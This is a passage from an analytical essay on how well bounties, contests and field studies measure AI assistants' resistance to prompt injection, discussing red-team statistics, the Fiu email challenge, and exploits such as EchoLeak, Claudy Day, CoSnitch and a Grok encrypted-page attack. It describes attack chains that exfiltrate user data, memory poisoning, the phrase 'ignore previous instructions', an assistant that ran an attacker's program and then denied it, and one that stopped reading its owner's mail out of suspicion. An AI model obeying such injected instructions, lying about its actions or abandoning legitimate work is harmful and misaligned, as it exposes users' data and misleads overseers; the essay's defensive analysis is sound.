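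The system card for Opus 4.8 describes a browser test that used professional red-teamers. Attacks on that model had a success rate near zero in Anthropic's previous, automated browser test, so the company had the red-teamers look for new attacks in more complex web environments. They developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then replayed them on the other models. With reasoning on and no safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on Opus 4.7 and broke 78.3% of the 129 environments. Anthropic warns that attacks found this way may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

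The zero that Opus 5 achieved two months later almost certainly came from a test with the same attacks. The Opus 5 card also uses 129 environments, and its results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical to those in the May card. If so, the professionals wrote the attacks for a model two releases older than Opus 5 and had no chance to adapt them to Opus 5 or auto mode. The zero is therefore weak evidence about what those professionals could do in a week of attacking Opus 5 directly.

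The two cards also show the effect of the safeguards separately. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Sonnet 4.6 in both the May and the June card. With safeguards, the rate fell from 23.6% in May to 1.16% in June, after Anthropic had introduced new ones. The model was the same and apparently so were the attacks, so the new safeguards must account for the drop. Anthropic says it kept the environments out of the models' training, but this leaves open whether it looked at the attacks while improving the safeguards.

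An advantage of hiring a red team is that the client can ask it to try harder. The standard version of Gray Swan's attack tool, Shade, found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The new version succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 24 of 40 coding scenarios, with reasoning on and no safeguards. It still failed in all 8,000 attempts on Mythos Preview, but what seems to be the same attacker succeeded in 8 of the 40 scenarios against Mythos 5, a later model.

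Willison quotes Boris Cherny as writing in July that Opus 5 was very hard to inject "across PI [prompt injection] evals and red teaming". The bounty for Opus 5 had not yet taken place, so the red teaming in the system card consisted of Shade's attacks and the professionals' older ones.

### Anthropic's live bounties

Anthropic held its first live bounty for the Opus 4.8 card and another for the Sonnet 5 card, both with Gray Swan. Each lasted one week and had a pool of prizes, so they were closer to small competitions for invited or self-selected experts than to most bug bounties, which are standing offers.

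The two bounties had nearly the same rules. Participants didn't know which models they were attacking, and each could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model. The Claude models ran at a high reasoning setting without the safeguards that protect them in products, while other companies' models ran as their customers get them, including any safeguards. The first bounty had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. The second had 11 new ones, with four each for tool use and coding, and three in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

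Anthropic says that in the first bounty Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Opus 4.7. In the second, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each had an attack success rate of 0.19%. The rate was 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the worst model in the test.

The figures for competitors are useful because there are few others like them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has only one figure on prompt injection, a score of 0.963 against known attacks that arrive through connectors. Anthropic has an interest in its rivals doing badly, but it could not easily have steered participants who didn't know which model was which, and any safeguards on the rival models would have helped those models' results.

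Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part, how many attempts they made or how large the prizes were, but the percentages give a rough minimum for the attempts. In computer-use scenarios, 0.07% of attempts on Sonnet 5 succeeded. Even one success in fewer than about 1,330 attempts would have given a higher rate, so there must have been at least that many. The same reasoning for coding and tool use brings the minimum to about 2,300 attempts on Sonnet 5. That is a reasonable amount of work, but it could have come from 20 dedicated experts or from 500 people who each tried a few times.

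As in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, participants gained nothing by repeating a success, which lowers the measured success rate. Someone who fails 99 times and then finds an email that works every time records a 1% success rate. A real attacker would keep sending that email, and each victim's risk would be close to 100%.

Shade attacked the same models in coding and computer-use tasks, also with reasoning on and without safeguards. The table compares Shade's success rate per attempt with that of the people in the second bounty.

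| Model | Tool use, bounty | Coding, bounty | Coding, Shade | Computer use, bounty | Computer use, Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.31% | 0.07% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.41% | 7.03% | 0.07% | 7.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 12.71% | 0.45% | 12.0% |

Shade did better than the bounty participants everywhere, and on Opus 4.8 in computer use it succeeded about a hundred times as often. Some of the gap is because Shade had trained on the scenarios it was tested in, and on Sonnet 4.6 itself for the coding test, while the bounty's scenarios were new to the participants. Shade's results could also include repeated successes.

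The bounty also found no successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in tool use. If tool use attracted about 1,330 attempts, as computer use must have, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But the bounty had only four tool-use scenarios, so someone with a different task can't rule out that similar attackers could break the model in up to 53% of new scenarios.

Anthropic calls the bounty results a lower bound on how robust its products are, since the products add safeguards. This is nearly always true, but a test may not show it when few attacks succeed. In Shade's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and eight with them. Anthropic attributes the difference to one scenario, in which none of 200 attempts worked without safeguards and one of 200 worked with them. Chance is a more likely explanation than harm from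 the safeguards. The attack probably had a small chance of working without them too, but all 200 attempts happened to fail.

### What companies pay for

A standing bounty has rules about which reports count. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded reports about the content of a model's answers, including jailbreaks, unless they led to a security problem it could verify in one of its services. The separate programme that Google set up for its AI products in October 2025 didn't pay for jailbreaks either. Its highest rewards, $20,000 before bonuses, were for attacks that made a product take a harmful action with a victim's account or data. Companies revise these terms often, so anyone who relies on a bounty as evidence should check the version in force at the time.

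Such rules are reasonable, because without them a company would receive thousands of screenshots of a chatbot saying something rude. But the rules also limit what we can conclude from a lack of reports. If a hidden instruction makes the woman's assistant leave an important email out of its summary, that is a prompt injection, even though no data has left her mailbox. A researcher who expects the company to reject this as harmless won't spend an afternoon writing it up.

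Unreliable attacks can disappear from the results in the same way. Suppose a programme pays only for attacks that work at least half the time. It would pay nothing for an email that succeeds once in 20 readings, yet an attacker who sent that email to 10,000 people would hijack about 500 assistants.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests of 2025

Two tests that Anthropic ran in the winter of 2024–25 are a well-known example of a bounty missing a weakness that turned up soon afterwards. The tests concerned jailbreaks, so the attacker was the user. The safeguards being tested, called Constitutional Classifiers, scan what users ask and what the model answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The main aim in both tests was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach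 that gets the model to answer every question on a list of forbidden ones.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 in about two months | About 3,700 in a week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Highest single reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

In the demonstration, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

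The two results are compatible with equally skilled attackers and equally strong defences. If one in 339 participants can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will contain nobody who does so 58% of the time. Counting hours instead of people gives 44%. We therefore don't need to assume that the public was better than the experts, or that the larger reward brought out better attackers, to explain why the first test found no universal jailbreak and the second did.

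The defences probably weren't equally strong, though. The private bounty tested a prototype that refused so many harmless requests that it would have been impractical as a product. Anthropic then developed a version that refused far fewer, and the demonstration seems to have used this later kind of system. A classifier that blocks less usually lets more attacks through. This difference between the tests is the most likely to have changed the result, though the shorter list of questions may also have contributed. The hours and the top reward were too similar to explain much.

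Money cannot have been the main motive in either test. A single reward of $15,000 comes to $5 per hour spent by participants in the private bounty, and the $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour.

### What an unclaimed reward is worth

Economists would expect people to look for a weakness as long as they think the search will pay. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new vulnerability. If a company offers $10,000 for a working attack and nobody claims the money, finding one presumably costs more than $10,000 in time and skill. The idea is attractive because no test can settle whether a system is secure, but a price can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain.

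The usual $510 pot in the test by Guo and colleagues shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a worker trying to get the secret PIN expects to be the only one who succeeds and values her time at $30 an hour. If we ignore her base pay, another hour is worth her while only if her chance of success in that hour is above 5.9%, which is $30 divided by $510. At exactly 5.9% an hour, a break would take 17 hours on average, or $510 of her time. If she stops, she must believe that a break would cost more than the reward.

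A criminal who expected to make $50,000 from the same weakness, and valued his time at the same rate, would keep trying until his chance of success fell below 0.06% an hour. He would be willing to work almost 1,700 hours on average, so the unclaimed $510 is not evidence that he would fail.

The number of people who look for a weakness matters as much as the reward. In that test, a worker facing the hardened model with its monitor succeeded 7.1% of the time. With the same weakness, a combination's pot would have gone unclaimed 93% of the time if one such worker had been assigned to it, and 29% of the time if 17 had, assuming their chances were independent. When a company publishes an unclaimed reward, the figure readers need most is how many able people tried for it.

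Some features of a bounty discourage people from searching. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a weakness. If our worker thought there was a 50% chance that somebody had already reported hers, her expected reward would fall from $510 to $255, and she would stop as soon as her chance of finding one dropped below 12% an hour. Narrow rules have a similar effect, because a finding that the company may reject is worth less to the finder. Reports of the best-known weaknesses are the most likely to be duplicates, so a bounty may receive few of them.

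Other features keep some attacks from being published or reported. Many programmes forbid participants to publish a weakness before the company has fixed it or given permission. An academic who needs a publication, or a security firm that wants publicity, may therefore prefer to forgo the reward. As with competition prizes, selling or using a reliable attack may pay better than reporting it, so when rewards are low, the most valuable attacks are the least likely to be reported.

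These problems are worse for prompt injection than for ordinary software flaws in one respect. A finder can prove an ordinary flaw by pointing to the line of code, and the company can remove the flaw by fixing that line. A prompt injection may be one of countless wordings that exploit the same tendency in a model. The company may reject the next wording as a duplicate even if its fix blocked only the first, and a participant whose report is rejected for that reason may not send another.

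Schechter also suggested getting more information from a bounty by letting the reward rise until somebody claims it. If a company starts at $500 and the first valid report arrives at $20,000, it has learned roughly what finding a break costs the people who were looking. If the reward stays at $200,000 for months, and the company's records show that skilled people made thousands of attempts, the most likely explanations are that the attack is very hard to find or that somebody else is paying more.

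## A public challenge with 6,000 attempts and no success

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval offered a cash prize to anyone who could email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret file. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and the secret never leaked. The upper bound of 0.05% in the discussion of the rule of three comes from this challenge. That bound depends on the assumption that each email was a separate, genuine attempt on an assistant in its normal state, and the details of the challenge give reasons to doubt this.

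### The rules of the challenge

The assistant, Fiu, used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work as a personal assistant with access to email, files and the web. Fiu's job was to read and summarize its incoming mail. The secret was in a file named secrets.env on the same machine.

Fiu's only special protection was a short text in its instructions. Four rules told it never to let an email make it reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or code, or send data to outside addresses. The June report shows only these four. An earlier account from 20 February, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), also shows a second block of rules. These declared secrets.env, the file participants were after, off limits, forbade quoting or paraphrasing it, and supplied a sentence for turning down requests. Together, the two blocks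 were about fifteen lines long.

Irarrázaval had also told Fiu not to reply to emails, because answering all of them would have cost too much. This too was only an instruction, since Fiu was able to send email, and getting it to do so was part of the challenge. A winning email therefore normally had to make Fiu both disclose the file and break the rule against replying. If one email in 100 could make it disclose the file, one in 100 could make it reply, and the two were independent, only one in 10,000 would do both. There would then be a 55% chance that all 6,000 emails failed.

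hackmyclaw (2026), the challenge's website, allowed any technique, language or encoding in the subject or body of an email, but no attacks on the server or through any other channel. The prize started at $100 of Irarrázaval's own money. Two companies, Corgea and Abnormal AI, added $200 and $500, an anonymous donor added $200, and on 26 February the prize reached $1,000. Most participants had already written by then, since 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders arrived in the first three days.

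### Attacks that got no answer

If an email failed, its sender got no reply, and the email appeared in a public log. The sender couldn't tell whether Fiu had recognized the attack, skipped the email, or been ready to disclose the file but obeyed the rule against replying. In *HackMyClaw* (2026), a discussion that the user hentrep started on the technology forum Hacker News, a participant called alexhans compared this to attacking a web service that never returns a response. Another, iLoveOncall, wondered whether Gmail's spam filter was stopping most of the emails before Fiu saw them, which would mean that those emails never tested the model.

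Irarrázaval made one exception on the first day, when he had Fiu send a mocking reply to the last 50 attacks. He didn't repeat this because of the cost.

Fiu's schedule also made it harder for attackers to learn from their attempts. Fiu checked its mail every hour at first and later every three hours. The automated search by Nasr's group needed a median of up to 110 queries for its first success. At one query every three hours, 110 queries would have taken almost two weeks, even if Fiu had answered every email.

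Irarrázaval wrote in hentrep's thread that the rule against replying was realistic, because most people who run OpenClaw would want to approve outgoing mail. He has a point, since a stranger who writes to somebody's assistant will often get no answer. But a serious attacker could first practise on their own copy of OpenClaw, connected to Opus 4.6, just as GPT-Red practised on a copy before it attacked the vending machine. Participants could have done this too, but few had much reason to pay for it when the prize was $100.

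### An assistant that expected attacks

Within hours of the launch, a user called jimrandomh predicted that Fiu would win for the wrong reason. Fiu was reading many emails at once, so a subtle request for the secret might appear among twenty crude ones that made its purpose obvious. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise. In his June report, he confirmed that obvious attacks early in a batch had made Fiu more suspicious of the rest, and said he had changed the set-up so that Fiu processed each email separately in a fresh context.

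The report doesn't date this change. On 17 February he had described separate processing as something he might try "someday", and the account from 20 February mentions only restarts. If the change came after 20 February, at least 4,000 of the emails arrived under the old conditions. The rule of three would then apply to only about 2,000 emails from the cleaner test, which gives a bound of 0.15%.

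Batches could also have helped an attacker. A user called mpeg reported winning an earlier challenge by confusing the model about where one participant's text ended and another's began, though nobody managed this with Fiu.

Fiu's memory also made it more likely to treat emails as attacks. OpenClaw assistants can keep notes between sessions, and after about 500 emails Fiu wrote in its notes that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". People had also emailed to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News. A user called tylervigen noticed that the public log had begun to label almost all incoming mail as an attack, including the kind of message it had earlier labelled as a friendly greeting. According to the February account, Fiu also started to skip emails because they looked like more injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

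A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one email in 1,000 would work on an unsuspecting assistant, and that suspicion makes each email 20 times less likely to work. If Fiu had never become suspicious, the chance of all 6,000 emails failing would have been only 0.2%. If it became suspicious after the first 500, the chance would have been 46%, so the challenge could easily have missed a weakness that an ordinary mailbox would almost certainly have revealed. The factor of 20 is invented, and restarts and fresh contexts may have reduced the effect of suspicion, although Irarrázaval doesn't say whether he also deleted the notes.

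The same bias can affect any test in which attacks are much more common than in normal use. The woman with the mailbox may get one hostile email among thousands of ordinary ones, so her assistant has no reason to expect it. Testers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's notes and written reasoning, as they did here, but a model may behave differently in a test without writing anything about it.

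Irarrázaval suggested that if suspicion had protected Fiu, the lesson might be to tell every assistant to treat all incoming email as an attack. The user lufenialif2 asked what that would do to an assistant that answers customers' questions. An attacker could tell the assistant that a security test was under way and that all later requests were fake, and it would stop serving real customers.

Nobody measured whether Fiu stayed useful. A user, RIMR, asked for evidence that it could still work for its owner, since instructions to refuse almost everything would also keep a secret safe. The skipped emails suggest that Fiu had become worse at its job. When strangers send so many attacks that an assistant stops reading its owner's mail, that is a kind of disruption, though the challenge counted this outcome as a success for the defence.

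The choice of secret also made the task easier. An assistant has practically no legitimate reason to email a file of passwords to a stranger, so a simple ban wouldn't get in the way of its work. But the woman may well want her assistant to send her tax documents to her accountant, and she can't write a rule in advance for every document in her mailbox. As iLoveOncall put it, the challenge had one target, one route of attack and a prompt written for that situation.

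### How good were the attackers?

The challenge's website describes the public log as a list of senders and times, without the emails' content. Participants on Hacker News also mention subject lines and labels. Such a log can show how many people wrote and how often, but not how many distinct ideas they had.

Participants sent an average of about three emails each. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, each of the 50 most active participants made about 4,800 attempts, about 80% of the total for this whole challenge. One of Fiu's attackers sent 20 variations in four minutes, which suggests that the attacker either used a program or put very little thought into each one. Some of the 6,000 emails, such as the congratulations, may not have been attacks.

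Irarrázaval writes that some attacks were surprisingly sophisticated. He mentions people who posed as administrators, invented emergencies and audits, or wrote in French, Spanish and Italian. But four of the six subject lines he quotes as examples of creativity contain the name of the secret file, which would make almost any reader suspicious. In his February account, he writes that the fake support tickets and appeals to authority "got closer" than the crude attacks, but he doesn't explain whether Fiu opened the file, drafted a reply or only took longer to refuse.

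### What the result supports

Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier, and he came away less worried. He credits Anthropic's training of Opus 4.6 and suspects a smaller model would have done worse. He also thinks the short instructions helped, because the model's written reasoning referred to them. Still, he wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions, and in February he said the open question was what sophisticated attackers with time and motivation could do.

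These conclusions are modest, and the evidence mostly supports them. Thousands of single emails, mostly from people who spent little time on them, failed to get a well-trained model to reveal a file it was instructed to protect. Many people would not have predicted this. A user called InsideOutSanta described an OpenClaw assistant on another model, Kimi K2.5, that revealed secrets to friends without any attack, because it mixed up who was talking to it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that not every model keeps secrets by default.

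We can't tell from the challenge how much the model and the rules each contributed to stopping the attacks, because Irarrázaval didn't test Opus 4.6 without the rules or a weaker model with them. The result also doesn't extend to other settings, such as the graphical interface where attacks usually broke Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, found the result surprising. Willison (2026) wrote that it matched his impression that training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed.

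Such an attacker already existed. On 3 March, veganmosfet (2026) reported in *BrokenClaw Part 3* that one email had made an OpenClaw assistant using Opus 4.6 run a stranger's program and then deny having done so. Such a program could have read any file the assistant could read. OpenClaw had warned the model, much as Fiu's rules did, to ignore any instructions in outside text to run system commands or reveal sensitive information. The same email might still have failed in the challenge, because this was veganmosfet's own installation and the warning was attached to the outside text, whereas Fiu's rules were part of its own instructions. The model and the software were the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome must come from the rules, the attacker's skill or the conditions of the test, but Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails don't show which.

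### The fallacy of cracking contests

Security companies ran challenges like this long before language models existed. They offered a large sum to anyone who broke their product and, when nobody claimed it, advertised the product as secure. Schneier (1998) argued in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests", an essay in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, that such a result shows only that nobody won, and he gave three reasons.

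First, most contests are unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they treat any weakness as a valid finding, even one with no immediate practical use. Contests often hide the design and accept only one kind of success. In the mid-1980s, the inventors of an encryption method called FEAL published an encrypted text and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and came to agree that it was badly flawed.

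Fiu's challenge was fairer than that. Participants knew the model, the software and roughly what the rules said, and the February account links to the assistant's configuration. But they could win only by getting the contents of secrets.env. If an email had made Fiu run a command or change its own files, Fiu would have broken one of its four rules, but the sender would have earned nothing. Irarrázaval doesn't report how many emails did this, so there may have been partial successes that nobody counted.

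Schneier's second reason is that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each work for 100 hours, they may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. This objection applies fully to Fiu. If each email took ten minutes to write, which is a guess, the participants spent about 1,000 hours in total but only half an hour each. In Anthropic's private test of its Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people averaged more than 16 hours each. Half an hour is enough to try an obvious idea, but not to study how a model reacts and build an attack based on that.

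His third reason is that prizes are poor incentives. Schneier valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at $125 an hour, so a prize of $10,000 would pay for two weeks' work, with no guarantee of winning. At the same rate, Fiu's first prize of $100 would pay for 48 minutes and the final $1,000 for a working day.

Money may not have mattered much here, though. Schneier made an exception for contests on problems that researchers already want to solve, such as RSA's factoring challenges, and many people are interested in breaking AI assistants. The front page of Hacker News also offered some fame. But a specialist can become known by publishing an attack without entering a contest. On 18 February, two weeks before the report on the single email, veganmosfet wrote in hentrep's thread that they had already injected an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6, and called the challenge unrealistic because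 Fiu had learned that it was under attack.

*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, adds that with contests, as with bounties, some people who can break a product will keep quiet until it is on sale and the knowledge is worth more. Participants also agreed that Irarrázaval could publish the text of their emails, so sending Fiu a working attack would have meant giving it away.

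Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person who broke into his house and stole a book. If nobody did, burglars might not have heard of the offer, or might have looked around and decided to return when there was something better to steal, so he concluded that the contest would have "proved nothing". That goes a little too far. If the front door had been wide open and 2,000 people had tried to get in, somebody would have stolen a book. Similarly, the prompt-injection challenge was likely to expose weaknesses that an amateur can find in half an hour, but unlikely to expose harder ones. The lack of successful attacks is therefore good evidence against the easy kind, which Irarrázaval had expected to find.

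Schneier prefers years of analysis by experts, but that is also harder to do with AI models. An encryption method can stay the same for decades, while Anthropic released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 within months of this challenge. A short contest may be one of the few public tests that outsiders can finish while people still use the model.

### How to run it again

A second challenge could keep the mailbox and the open invitation but should hide the attacks among ordinary mail. For every hostile email, the organizer might add 50 harmless ones, such as invoices, meeting requests and questions from colleagues. Each hostile email would go to a fresh copy of the assistant with no notes from earlier attacks. The organizer would also set ordinary tasks, such as forwarding an invoice to the accountant, and publish the share the assistant completed. An assistant that protected its secrets by ignoring its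 mail would then score badly.

The mailbox could hold 40 different targets instead of one file with a telltale name. Some could be documents that the assistant may send to some people but not to others. The organizer should record every forbidden action, such as an unapproved reply or an attempt to run code, even if no secret leaks.

Participants need to see what their emails did. Irarrázaval says that with unlimited credits he would have Fiu reply to everyone, because an exchange of 20 emails is more dangerous than 20 single attempts. Showing each participant a record of the assistant's actions would help them even more. The organizer could also give them a copy of the assistant to practice on, so they wouldn't have to wait three hours between attempts.

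The most useful addition would be a control, like the hidden old model suggested above for the Arena. Without telling participants, the organizer would send some of their emails to an older model or to the same model without the protective rules. Irarrázaval also wanted to test weaker models, to find out where the defence starts to fail. If nobody broke the control either, the attackers were too weak or something in the set-up was blocking them. The organizer could check the set-up separately by sending an attack known to work on the control. If the attack never arrives, the spam filter is probably responsible. If it works but the log shows a failure, the grading is wrong.

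Repeating the best attempts would deal with the model's randomness. The 6,000 emails cost a little over $500 in API fees, or about 8 cents each, so running the 500 most promising ones 20 times each would cost roughly $800, or somewhat more with a fresh context every time. Skilled labour would cost far more. Hiring twenty proven attackers for a week at Schneier's old rate would cost $100,000, which is too much for a weekend project but affordable for a company that wants to claim its model is immune.

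Suppose these attackers reached 30 of the 40 targets on the unprotected copy and none on the protected one. Readers would then know that the attackers were capable and that the rules had stopped them. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of similar new targets they could reach would still be about 7%.

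## Attacks on products in use

Fiu, the assistant in the February challenge, guarded one secret file for a contest. Products in use hold people's real mail, files and passwords, and attackers can target them in any way, including ways that a test's rules would exclude. Testers rarely attack a live product, although GPT-Red attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office. Reports about products can therefore reveal weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss.

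### Four assistants with a way in

Security researchers found all four of the weaknesses below, and none of their reports describes a criminal using one.

| Case | Product | Reported to the vendor | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Fixed in May 2025, a month before publication |
| Claudy Day | Claude.ai | Before publication in March 2026 | Injection fixed before publication; work on two related flaws continued |
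| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot Personal | December 2025 | Fixed on 18 August 2026 |
| Encrypted web page | Grok web chat | 3 June 2026 | Report acknowledged; attack still worked on 19 August |

In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking business email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential details into a web address, which the employee's software opened automatically. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* (2025) that the attack got past a classifier that looked for injections, a filter that removed outside links and a browser rule that allowed only approved sites, so the surrounding software failed as well as the model.

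The researchers, from the firm Aim Labs, bypassed these protections one at a time. After they had bypassed the first two, the employee still had to click on a link, and the browser rule blocked their first version that needed no click. An adaptive attacker works this way, and Aim Labs could do it on the real product. Its own report, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), mentions several such attack chains. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, and Microsoft told customers they didn't need to act.

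The fix did not secure the product for long. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 another security firm, Varonis, disclosed a way to steal emails, calendar entries and files through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim only had to click a genuine Microsoft link once.

*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how Oasis Security combined three flaws in Anthropic's products. A user who clicked on a Google ad showing a genuine claude.com address could land in a Claude chat with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions she couldn't see. Once she pressed Enter, Claude would search her past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's account.

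The software was mainly at fault here, because it gave Claude the hidden instructions as part of the user's own message. Most tests of indirect injection put the attacker's text in an email, a file or a web page, and a model can get a perfect score by ignoring every instruction in such material. That model might still have obeyed the hidden prompt, because to resist it, the model would have had to question a request that seemed to come from its user.

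Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar failure. One click on a link made Copilot run an attacker's prompt in the victim's account. Copilot could then search connected email, files and calendars and send out the results. The model also failed in a separate flaw, where a hostile web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory if a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instruction would survive a password change and affect later conversations until the user deleted it.

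The Grok attack also began with a request to summarize a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions that Grok could decrypt but filters couldn't. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation. The model followed instructions from the web page, and the software let it contact an unknown address without the user's approval. Adversa argues that changes to the software would be enough to stop such attacks. The firm has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells software of this kind, but requiring users to approve new addresses would have given them a chance to stop this attack.

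Cyber Security News reports that the attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. The failures came from errors in decryption, not from Grok refusing or a filter blocking the page, so a more capable model might have been easier to attack.

Lists of AI incidents do not always separate demonstrations like these from real thefts. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classifies the Grok case as "directly linked to harm", although Cyber Security News knew of no reported abuse. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated and can be inaccurate. For example, the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says CoSnitch affected both 365 Copilot and Copilot Personal, whereas Varonis names only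 Copilot Personal. The number of entries in such a list is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks have taken place.

### Injections on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for attacks outside staged demonstrations. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They then checked the matches, partly in groups. About half of the 31,206 matches were real instructions to AI systems. The others included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

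Few of the 15,387 injections were attempts at theft, and only 13 were aimed at confidential information. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, for instance by making them produce random numbers. Thousands more were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 promoted a product, person or source. The site's own operator had placed the injection in 78% of cases.

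Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on summarizing pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

The 15,387 injections came from only 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of the total. If a new model ignored every injection, the rule of three would give an upper limit on their success rate of 0.8% when each template is counted once, rather than 0.02% when every injection is counted. Even the 0.8% limit applies only to similarly crude attacks.

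A search for known phrases also misses the attacks that matter most for a claim of immunity. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that their count is a lower bound, since they may have missed disguised or non-English injections. A phrase search would also have missed the encrypted instructions for Grok and the EchoLeak email, which was private and contained no obvious attack phrase.

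SecurityWeek reports that Google searched the same kind of archive for known patterns and used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found mostly experiments and pranks. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought such simple commands were unlikely to work. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools.

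Some companies inject prompts for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) says this worked on Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants. Users would have had no reason to suspect that later recommendations were biased.

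### Attacks on coding agents

More capable attackers appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with an account can report a fault in a public project, and many projects now have an AI agent read the reports. These agents often hold access tokens, which work like passwords. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million fault reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They used AI models to narrow the results, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

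They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. In 19, the attacker tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, and in 16, to use the agent for a side job. In a hidden request, one attacker asked a coding agent to add a command to a game that would secretly give the attacker a million points. Attackers addressed 24 of the attacks to a specific agent that the project ran. In nine, they named that agent's real tools or output fields, so they must have studied the project's set-up first. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic.

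Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The replay can't show whether the agents that first received the attacks obeyed them. Even if a model resisted all 43, the success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 6.7%. The search also left out attacks in visible text, which agents read as easily as hidden text.

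The study shows how unreliable automatic counts of attacks can be. An AI classifier had labelled 1,019 of the items reviewed by hand as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It had given the other 11 real attacks a different label. A company that publishes the number of injections its detector has blocked may therefore be counting mostly harmless text and missing some real attacks.

### Why few reported incidents prove little

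An agent may have a clean record because nobody has attacked it. At a rate of one attack per 3.3 million items, an agent that reads a million items on GitHub has a 74% chance of seeing no attacks. It would have to read about 10 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Since attackers favour prominent projects, an agent in an obscure project could go much longer without an attack.

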